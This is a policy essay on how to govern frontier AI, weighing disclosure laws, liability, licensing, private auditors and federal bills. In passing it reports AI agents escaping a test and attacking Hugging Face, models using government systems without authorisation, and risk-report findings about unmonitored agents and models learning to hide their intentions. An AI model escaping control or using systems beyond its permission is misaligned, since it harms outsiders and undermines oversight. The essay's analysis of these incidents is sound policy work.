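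Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. Those people can't enforce the duty in court, because Delaware law gives that power only to shareholders with a large enough stake. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to the public. He notes that the prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Legislators might find such a statement useful, but investors would have little use for it unless the harm was likely to cost the company money.

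### What each reader could act on

| Reader | Can act on now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurer | The developer's private records; its published test results | Details of incidents at other developers; tests that all developers run in the same way |
| Customer's insurer | Transparency reports; outside tests such as Gray Swan's | Failure rates in everyday use; how many other policyholders depend on the same model |
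| Courts | Frameworks and transparency reports; internal documents they order a company to produce | Reliable records of how an attacker used a model |
| Investors | Prospectuses, risk reports, news of lawsuits | Forecasts behind threshold decisions; estimates of harm to outsiders |

None of the three state laws makes developers disclose how heavily particular industries depend on their models. Without this information, an insurer with 1,000 policies may not know whether it has 1,000 separate risks or one very large one. A developer could publish the share of hospitals, banks or power companies that use its models. It wouldn't have to name any customers, and the figures would reveal almost nothing about how the models work.

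Detailed incident reports would help more of these readers than any other document. Insurers could use them to estimate how often safeguards fail, investors could compare companies, and plaintiffs could show that a developer had received a warning. That last use could discourage honest reporting, because a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold. If California published the reports after developers had fixed the weaknesses, it could bar their use in court, as Congress did with the lists of dangerous roads. Victims would lose one piece of evidence, but they could still demand the logs.

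## How disclosure ranks against liability, licensing and technical standards

Many free-market writers would rather let courts deal with AI accidents than have officials try to prevent them. Others fear lawsuits more than a modest disclosure law, and a few want neither. Most of these writers oppose both licensing and compulsory technical standards.

| Tool | Knowledge the state needs | Cost to entrants | Room for experiment | Power against irreversible harm | Ease of repeal |
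|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little to require it, more to use the reports | Low if small companies are exempt | High | Weak unless somebody acts on the reports | Moderate |
| Liability | Courts need it only after harm occurs | Low until someone sues, then possibly ruinous | High, though fear of lawsuits may reduce it | Weak if damage exceeds the company's assets | Slow; courts adjust it case by case |
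| Licensing | Most; officials must judge safety in advance | High, from testing and delay | Low | Strong if officials can recognise the danger | Hard once an agency exists |
| Technical standards | High; officials must know which safeguards work | Moderate to high | Limited by the required methods | Strong against well-understood dangers only | Hard, though voluntary standards are easier |

The last column is the most disputed. Ball argues in Big Think that regulation is too often a "one-way ratchet", while courts can make liability either stricter or looser. His own example only partly supports this. In the mid-20th century, reformers made it much easier for consumers to sue manufacturers, which contributed to a near-collapse of parts of the liability insurance industry. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, later softened, but slowly and with help from legislatures, and a young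 industry could suffer a lot during such a delay.

Technical standards go out of date too fast. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), Ball warned that a safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Voluntary standards can also become law. In a late-2024 Hyperdimensional essay, he complained that state bills were turning the federal AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide covering almost every imaginable harm, into a legal minimum.

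### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and when it costs less to administer than regulation. Regulation works well when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or might never be sued for it.

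Developers know far more about their models than any official does, which is a reason to prefer liability. Their advantage is smaller than in most industries, though, because they can also fail to foresee what their models will do. OpenAI, for example, didn't foresee its own agents' escape.

A large developer can compensate customers for some harms, such as leaked records, but an accident could cost more than the company is worth.

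A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit also varies, because some harms are harder to trace than others. Hugging Face could identify whose agents had attacked it, but the victims of an epidemic might never learn that a model had helped someone make the pathogen, let alone which model.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors must visit safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million. Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100 million a year for it in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. Even that is small compared with the damage a serious accident could do.

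An example shows how these factors interact. Suppose two developers could each spend $100 million on the same precaution. It would prevent $400 million of expected harm from the first developer's models but only $40 million from the second's, which are less dangerous. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to require the precaution from both or from neither. Requiring it from both produces a net benefit of $240 million.

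If the companies instead had to pay for all the harm they caused, only the first would take the precaution, and the net benefit would be $300 million. But if the first company expected to pay for less than a quarter of the harm, it would skip the precaution too, and the rule would be better than liability. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for only 5 per cent of a $1 trillion accident.

Disclosure can improve the rule. If the regulator could tell from the reports which company was more dangerous, it could require the precaution from that company alone and gain the remaining $60 million.

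Shavell (1983) concluded in a working paper that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave the typical tort mainly to liability. By this reasoning, courts should handle most harm from AI products, but catastrophic risk also needs direct regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that using both tools is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies don't always pay for the harm they do. A rule can set a minimum, and liability gives the riskiest companies a reason to exceed it.

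### Putting the courts first

The common law, which judges develop by deciding individual cases, already applies to AI. It requires people and companies to take reasonable care, so a legislature doesn't have to predict each new danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) questions the popular idea of "future-proofing" the law and starts from the common law instead. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than other kinds of liability because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders.

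People who rank liability first see disclosure as a supplement to it. They think disclosure can give courts evidence and reveal dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, but that the prospect of paying damages is what makes companies careful.

Kevin Frazier, another free-market writer, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI development are still forming, according to Weil (2025) in *The Case for AI Liability*. Weil replies that the moratorium on state AI laws Frazier favours could replace emerging forms of accountability with "a regulatory vacuum".

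The common law's record with new technology is also less neutral than its supporters sometimes suggest. Ball's Big Think article describes how 19th-century trains killed livestock that wandered onto the tracks. Older precedent would generally have required the railway companies to build fences, but courts in the northern states made neighbouring landowners responsible instead, because they wanted railways to spread quickly. Ball admires this willingness to accommodate progress. But the courts made outsiders bear part of the railways' risk, and outsiders have no comparable way to protect themselves from an engineered epidemic.

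### Ball's changing view of liability

In 2024, Ball wanted Congress to shift responsibility towards users. The bill he wrote with Brian Chau and Van Lindberg, the BALANCE AI Act, contained a "rebuttable presumption" of user responsibility. As From the New World explains, if someone misused a model and hurt another person, the law would presume the user was responsible. The developer might share or take over the responsibility if the user could show that a failure of the model caused the harm.

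Liability works reasonably well when a business uses a chatbot to defame a competitor. It would help a town much less if a hacker attacked its water plant, because the hacker might be untraceable or have no money.

Ball expanded on his objections to open-ended liability in April 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*. He imagines a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and the agents then defame its rivals. The company, the start-up that built the agents and the developer of the underlying model might all share the blame. Lawyers would have a reason to pursue the developer because it has the most money, and one judge's opinion could then set policy for the whole industry.

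Ball also imagines a lawyer using the developer's published safety framework to prove that it knew about the risk. A disclosure duty therefore costs a company more when courts can impose large damages, so someone who shares Ball's fears would want to combine it with some protection from lawsuits.

Ball's paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed such a trade. Developers that chose to be certified by a private body under government oversight would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse. Ball wouldn't have protected them from the consequences of their own failures. In the April essay, he gave the "outlandish" example of an xAI model that escapes during internal testing and scams people online, and said xAI should be liable. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

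Ball became more positive about the courts after a lawsuit in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball called the case the tort system "working as designed". He noted that the case largely concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to please and agree with its user. The European Union's AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 didn't mention sycophancy, although lawmakers had spent enormous effort anticipating other harms. Ball concluded that regulators often guess wrongly about which harms will occur, whereas courts deal with harms that have already happened.

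By that autumn, in his Hyperdimensional essay on his federal bill, he relied on existing common law and said AI needed no new liability statutes for the next few years, though he thought Congress might have to change the law profoundly later. In June 2026, shortly before he joined OpenAI, he again suggested a liability safe harbour as one possible reward for certified developers.

Ball therefore came to trust courts with ordinary harms, but he never accepted that developers should be liable for everything their customers do. In Big Think, he conceded that common law is often ill-suited to catastrophes such as pandemics, because the company would go bankrupt regardless of what it had done. For that reason, his 2025 bill left catastrophic risk largely to disclosure.

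### Rules on misuse alone

Chau instead wanted mainly to protect the freedom to research and publish models. The BALANCE Act would have left states free to set rules on fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in medicine. Alliance for the Future's policy brief for the bill, *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models*, summarised the principle as holding people responsible for how they use AI. Under this approach, a developer would have no special duty to publish anything and would rarely be liable for somebody else's crime.

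Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the usual argument for regulating uses of AI, which is that developers can experiment without licences or extensive technical standards. Officials also have little to learn, since they already understand fraud. But the approach depends on deterring the user. A terrorist who expects to die may not care about punishment, and the Hugging Face attack had no malicious user to punish.

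The Trump administration moved partly in this direction in March 2026. According to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, the administration's proposal would override state AI laws and shield companies from some liability, but keep generally applicable laws in force. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which strongly opposed the plan.

### The comparison with drug approval

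Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must run certain experiments and get a government licence that depends on the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. The appeal of applying this system to AI is that officials could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, which neither a court nor a disclosure law does.

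Sexton argues that the most powerful models should be vetted as cars, medicines and nuclear technology are. The car example is weak, because American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. Medicines are a better comparison, but a drug trial tests a fixed product on patients with a particular disease. A general-purpose model has many uses, people keep looking for ways around its safeguards, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI.

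Delay is also expensive. Ball points out that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $1 billion a month during that time, a two-month review would cost its developer $2 billion, assuming rivals kept working. If the review's only benefit is to reduce the risk of a $1 trillion accident, it must lower that risk by 0.2 percentage points to be worth $2 billion. The cost to society could be lower, because some sales would go to rivals, or higher, because customers would have to wait.

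Ball adds that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model. He also fears that restricted release would leave the best AI to governments and a few powerful companies. Sexton admits that the FDA can take years to act and that a White House could abuse control over releases.

A licensing law might also face legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines constraints from the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.

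### Vetting without a law

The US government began controlling AI model releases in June 2026 without a licensing law. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary 30-day testing programme. The order explicitly ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence. Anthropic then released Fable, a commercial version of its powerful Mythos model, with strict safeguards. A few days later, officials learned that another company had found a way around some of those safeguards.

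Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts what followed. Officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, but Anthropic didn't. The government responded with export controls that barred everyone except "U.S. persons" from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check which users qualified, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. By late June, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

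Ball compares this to a country with no FDA, where officials boast that they don't license drugs. A company releases a promising medicine without taking a voluntary safety review, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Nobody knows whether the government wants a remedy for this side effect, a remedy for all side effects or an apology.

The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in statute, it must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Anthropic had none of these protections. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

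The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable, but Sexton says it didn't explain what had made the model safe. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that, over several rounds of negotiation, Anthropic had to demonstrate the software that makes Fable refuse dangerous requests. Leicht adds that this kind of safeguard can't protect an open-weight model, because users can remove it with further training. If officials made such safeguards a general condition of release, they would in effect ban the most capable open-weight models.

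These events strengthen the case for a formal process but not necessarily for licensing. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law could make it fairer and more predictable. Ball also wants Congress to pass a law, but says he isn't proposing an "FDA for AI". He thinks elected politicians should decide what is fair and how much risk to accept, while technical bodies judge questions such as how serious a particular jailbreak is. He would give the technical work to private auditors under public oversight.

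Two proposals stop short of a licence. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a pre-release evaluation that couldn't block the model, with liability as a backstop, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even during development. But, as Sexton complains, it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model is safe to release.

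### Koonin's case for limited ambitions

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the free-market Hoover Institution, opposes approval before release for a different reason. Koonin, a physicist and former Energy Department official, doubts that any government can control how capable AI becomes, and gives three reasons:

- Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a computer cluster training a dangerous model looks much like one doing ordinary work.
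- Countries tend to abandon agreements that become costly, and AI brings military as well as economic advantages.
- Restraint would mean giving up better medicine, forecasts and productivity, so voters and industries would resist it.

He would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He also wants stronger defences for critical infrastructure and public funding for research into how models work. He warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater".

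Koonin's first reason is weaker for today's frontier models than for later ones. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they use enormous data centres, so the government knows whom to regulate. Identifying developers would be much harder once cheaper methods let others match those models. Licensing might then delay the risks but not prevent them permanently.

He also objects that a developer unhappy with domestic supervision could move abroad or release its models openly. The same could happen under his own proposal, though a lighter duty gives companies less reason to leave. His proposal also goes beyond disclosure, because he likes the idea of examiners who can require a company to reduce a risk before it becomes a crisis. With that power, the government would sometimes decide how much safety is enough.

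### When each ordering is right

Putting liability first makes sense when victims can identify the developer, the developer can pay, and early cases are small enough for everyone to learn from them. Many chatbot errors, data leaks and defamation claims meet these conditions. Rules on misuse can come first when the main danger comes from a person whom authorities can find and deter.

Disclosure should come first when officials don't yet know what to require, a mistaken rule would be hard to undo, and there is probably time to act on what developers disclose before an irreversible disaster.

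A technical standard is better than disclosure when people already know a safeguard that works. Koonin and Ball both support having suppliers screen synthetic DNA orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. A legislature doesn't need years of reports from AI developers before requiring this screening.

Licensing deserves priority only if the first serious accident would be too large to compensate, official tests could detect the danger, and similar models would be unavailable elsewhere for long enough to make the delay worthwhile. If the tests were unreliable, a licence might give people false confidence in a dangerous model. The licence would also have to cover internal use, because the attack on Hugging Face began during testing and a rule about public release would not have stopped it.

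Much therefore depends on whether small accidents come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning about runaway agents that did fairly little damage, and it led to investigations, a lawsuit and OpenAI's request for broader reporting rules. An engineered pathogen might come without such a warning. If the first one killed millions of people, no court could compensate them, and a disclosure law would have helped only if somebody had acted on the reports in time.

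## Whether published reports inform policy without outside checks

Officials can use a report to address a danger only if the report mentions it. Under SB 53, a developer chooses the tests, runs them, writes the summary and decides what to leave out. Critics who want stronger rules think this makes the reports a poor guide for policy, even when everything in them is true.

### A developer that tests itself

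Suppose a model is dangerous, and each test has a 30 per cent chance of missing this. A developer that runs one test and publishes the result will wrongly reassure the public 30 per cent of the time. If it runs five independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result, the figure rises to 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). Leaving out the other four results might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but an outsider would have to learn that those tests existed to notice the omission. The developer may also mislead the public without meaning to, if its staff trust the test that agrees with what they already believed.

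In its November 2025 critique of SB 53, ARI complained that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expected the state to catch only fairly egregious breaches. It also objected that the law gives nobody the power to respond to an emergency and doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

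The last objection is slightly overstated, because a company must follow whatever its own framework promises about reducing risk. The complaint about the lack of outside checks has held up better, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws and followed an attack that another company had exposed.

xAI's framework shows how little a company can publish. Bullock describes it as a bare-bones document that covers the company's safety practices in cursory, general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about the existential risks of superintelligence. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI as open as its competitors.

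### What came out in 2026

Supporters of disclosure predict that better information will lead to better rules. Their best evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos's cyber capabilities. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a House bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and Bullock reports that she cited the Mythos announcement as her reason. The episode is weaker evidence for making disclosure mandatory, because Anthropic had its own reasons to publicise such an advance.

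Anthropic also prompted a policy change by reporting misconduct by its own models. In late September, it discovered that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation, in one case as early as May. It told officials and published a report on 9 October. The same day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement didn't specify consequences for companies that don't comply.

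The incident reports required by California's SB 53 had no visible influence on the federal bills. The state has not yet published its first yearly summary of the reports, so members of Congress had no public data from them while writing the bills.

Longer documents can also contain embarrassing admissions. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several lapses disclosed there. The company had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from the grading process, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also once run unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources without monitoring them.

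METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

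METR had also found problems in earlier reports. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version of its sabotage report in March, so outside review can also improve reports.

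| What came out in 2026 | Who revealed it | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's cyber capabilities | Anthropic | Trahan supported a federal bill |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | State investigations and a lawsuit |
| Unauthorised use of government and other systems | Anthropic | White House told companies to report incidents |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | METR, using internal data | A British committee asked for the full assessment |

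Companies disclosed some unfavorable information about themselves, and officials acted on it. But showing that Anthropic's public evidence was too reassuring required an outsider with access to confidential material. None of these disclosures clearly depended on a state law.

### How independent verification would work

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Dean Ball is one of the paper's many co-authors, but he and most of the others don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

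The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A favourable audit today would therefore be useful evidence, but a determined company could still have misled the auditor. The audit's conclusion could also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changed its system, so yearly audits like Illinois's seem too infrequent.

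The most detailed plan for licensed verifiers is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers that, over 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold an unfavorable one. The report would also have to describe any significant limits on the verifier's access.

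The public would see a redacted copy, but federal officials could read the whole report and review any redaction that looked too broad. This would avoid the problem in Illinois, where the officials who enforce the law may see only what the company chooses to leave in.

The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard could be lenient. Suppose a model would produce $50 billion in benefits and had a 4 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion accident. The expected damage is $40 billion, so the model would seem to pass even if a $200 million precaution could remove most of the risk. An economist would also ask whether each further precaution was worth its cost. The department could set stricter minimum requirements, but officials would then make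 more of the decisions that free-market analysts want to leave to companies.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) relies less on private verifiers. ARI doubts that a healthy market for verification exists yet, so it wants government examiners to start the work. They would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers could later take over much of the work of checking that companies follow their frameworks, but never the work of judging the frameworks against federal standards.

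| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | ARI's blueprint, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Licensed private verifiers | Government at first; accredited private verifiers may join later |
| Who chooses the private verifier | The developer | The developer chooses one; eventually the government assigns another |
| How verifiers get their fees | From the developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | From developers, through a fund that the regulator runs |
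| Protection from lawsuits for developers that pass | None in the verification section | None |
| Protection from lawsuits for verifiers | Immune over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct | Limited at first, then less as the government relies on them more |

ARI also proposes that developers report to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and within four business days of any major change. This would deal with the danger that METR studied at Anthropic, which SB 53 doesn't specifically cover. Most of the information would stay confidential, but the government would publish combined figures.

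### Ball's private certifiers and Stout's objections

Under Ball's 2025 plan for private governance, certification by a private body would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. A developer could also stay out of the system and remain open to those lawsuits. The plan appeals to market-oriented analysts because private specialists might update their standards faster than an agency could, and the government wouldn't have to approve each model.

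Ball's 2024 scheme with Kokotajlo relied on publication and whistleblowers. He has since moved well beyond it, and in June 2026 he still favoured private auditors.

The main danger in his 2025 plan is that a mistaken certificate would protect a careless developer. If someone used the developer's model to poison a town's water, the town might be unable to sue the developer. If Congress also gave verifiers the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, the town would have nobody to sue except the attacker. ARI rejects legal protection for developers for a similar reason, and says verifiers shouldn't have it once the public depends on their work.

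Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes a free-market case against independent verification. He accepts that it has some appeal and notes that it seemed to push companies in simulations to fix underlying problems instead of just protecting themselves. But he thinks it would require much more state power than its supporters suggest. Verifiers would need government licences, access to companies' private systems, and the authority to demand information and suspend certificates. In his view, this would reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries rather than replace it.

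The FRONTIER Act, which came out two months later, largely supports his prediction. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, set minimum requirements for their assessments and revoke the licences of those that performed badly. Using private verifiers therefore does not necessarily reduce government involvement.

Stout's second objection is that verifiers would be paid by the companies they judge, much as credit-rating agencies are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

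A verifier could face the same temptation. Suppose it makes $3 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A strict report would lose it the client and $15 million in profit. A lenient report on a careless developer has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a scandal that costs the verifier $100 million, an average loss of $5 million. The verifier can therefore expect to be $10 million better off if it is lenient. If the regulator assigned the work and paid for it from a common fund, a strict report would not reduce the verifier's profit.

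The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. A verifier could lose its licence for approving unsafe models, and the licence might be worth more to it than a single contract. But immunity from most lawsuits would lower the cost of a scandal. Bullock has a similar worry about the Illinois law. He expects auditors there to compete to cause developers the least trouble.

ARI's remedies include rotating verifiers, restricting job moves between verifiers and developers, and limiting how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one company. The revenue limit would be hard to set because there are so few frontier developers. A specialist verifier that divided its work equally among four of them would get 25 per cent of its revenue from each, so a lower limit would exclude it unless it found other customers.

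Stout also thinks verification has the wrong target. Most of the scenarios that worry people involve someone gaining a particular dangerous capability, so he would rather monitor access to the most sensitive capabilities. A developer might check who its customers are, as banks do. Stout also wants wide access to defensive AI and clear rules against misuse, though he doesn't claim this approach is obviously correct. Monitoring access could work well against a criminal customer, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, where there was no customer to check.

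### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outside evaluators much deeper access without a law requiring it. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
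| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers. METR seems to have broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, since Anthropic describes that access as similar to an employee's. OpenAI uses four organisations, so it depends less on one evaluator's judgment, but each sees only what its agreement covers. METR works with both companies, so if it missed a problem or became too close to them, the public would lose one of its best checks on each.

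The right to publish a conclusion also doesn't guarantee that readers can test it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

More companies may soon have outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract. The value of the auditing pledge will depend on what the auditors can see and publish.

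### From transparency to licensing in six months

Federal proposals became much more demanding in the second half of 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a draft from June, copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. It added licensed auditors, minimum quality standards for published documents and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bullock objected that a developer could hire an auditor and open its records, but might then ignore the auditor's advice. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the draft did too little.

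*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. The bill had five original co-sponsors, including Trahan, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It would require licensed verifiers for the biggest companies and yearly audits of a wider group.

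The bill would also make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell below California's threshold. The attack probably did not prompt the broader wording, since the bill's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI confirmed its role.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that might go further. Stan reported in September that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The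 negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), about how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Two more proposals had followed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

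| Proposal | Outside checks | Government power over models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Licensed private auditors | Rules on the quality of reports; penalties for obstructing audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the biggest companies | Emergency orders | Introduced in the House; Trahan has a revised version |
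| Senate draft, September | Disputed | Duty of care; power to block releases | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verifiers | Approval before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards; power to block releases | House discussion draft |

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Hashim and colleagues note that the three latest would all leave stronger state laws in place. Ball's 2025 proposal to trade federal disclosure for preemption now looks much less likely to succeed, since the newest bills would impose more duties on companies and give them less protection from state laws.

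### Visibility first, or a path to control?

Free-market critics who fear that reporting leads to control can point to Congress, where members went in six months from proposing transparency and audits to proposing government approval for new models. The proposals have mostly added duties for developers, and the FRONTIER Act reuses much of the language of California's SB 53. California had already defined frontier models and catastrophic risk, which made it easier for Congress to attach stronger powers to the same definitions.

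But mandatory reports don't seem to have driven the change. Trahan responded to a product announcement, and the attack on Hugging Face became public because a victim disclosed it. The Trump administration was restricting releases by June, before Congress had passed any disclosure law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Officials were therefore willing to take control without first building a reporting system.

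This is also a problem for Ball's side, because if mandatory reports had little influence on the new proposals, 2026 provides little evidence that such reports lead to better rules. The strongest evidence that information matters comes from companies' voluntary announcements and outsiders' discoveries.

One provision of the SAFE AI Act may be an exception. It would let officials limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of its research. METR and Anthropic had published evidence of faster AI-assisted research a few weeks earlier, so the provision addresses a danger that disclosure had just made more visible. Given the timing, the evidence may have influenced the provision, but legislators may have been working on the idea for much longer.

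A better test will be whether legislators ever remove a duty because the reports show it isn't needed. ARI's blueprint calls for far more regulation than most free-market analysts would accept, but it would make Congress consider that question. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would first review whether each part had worked. A market-oriented supporter could ask for the same nine-year limit in a law that required only disclosure.
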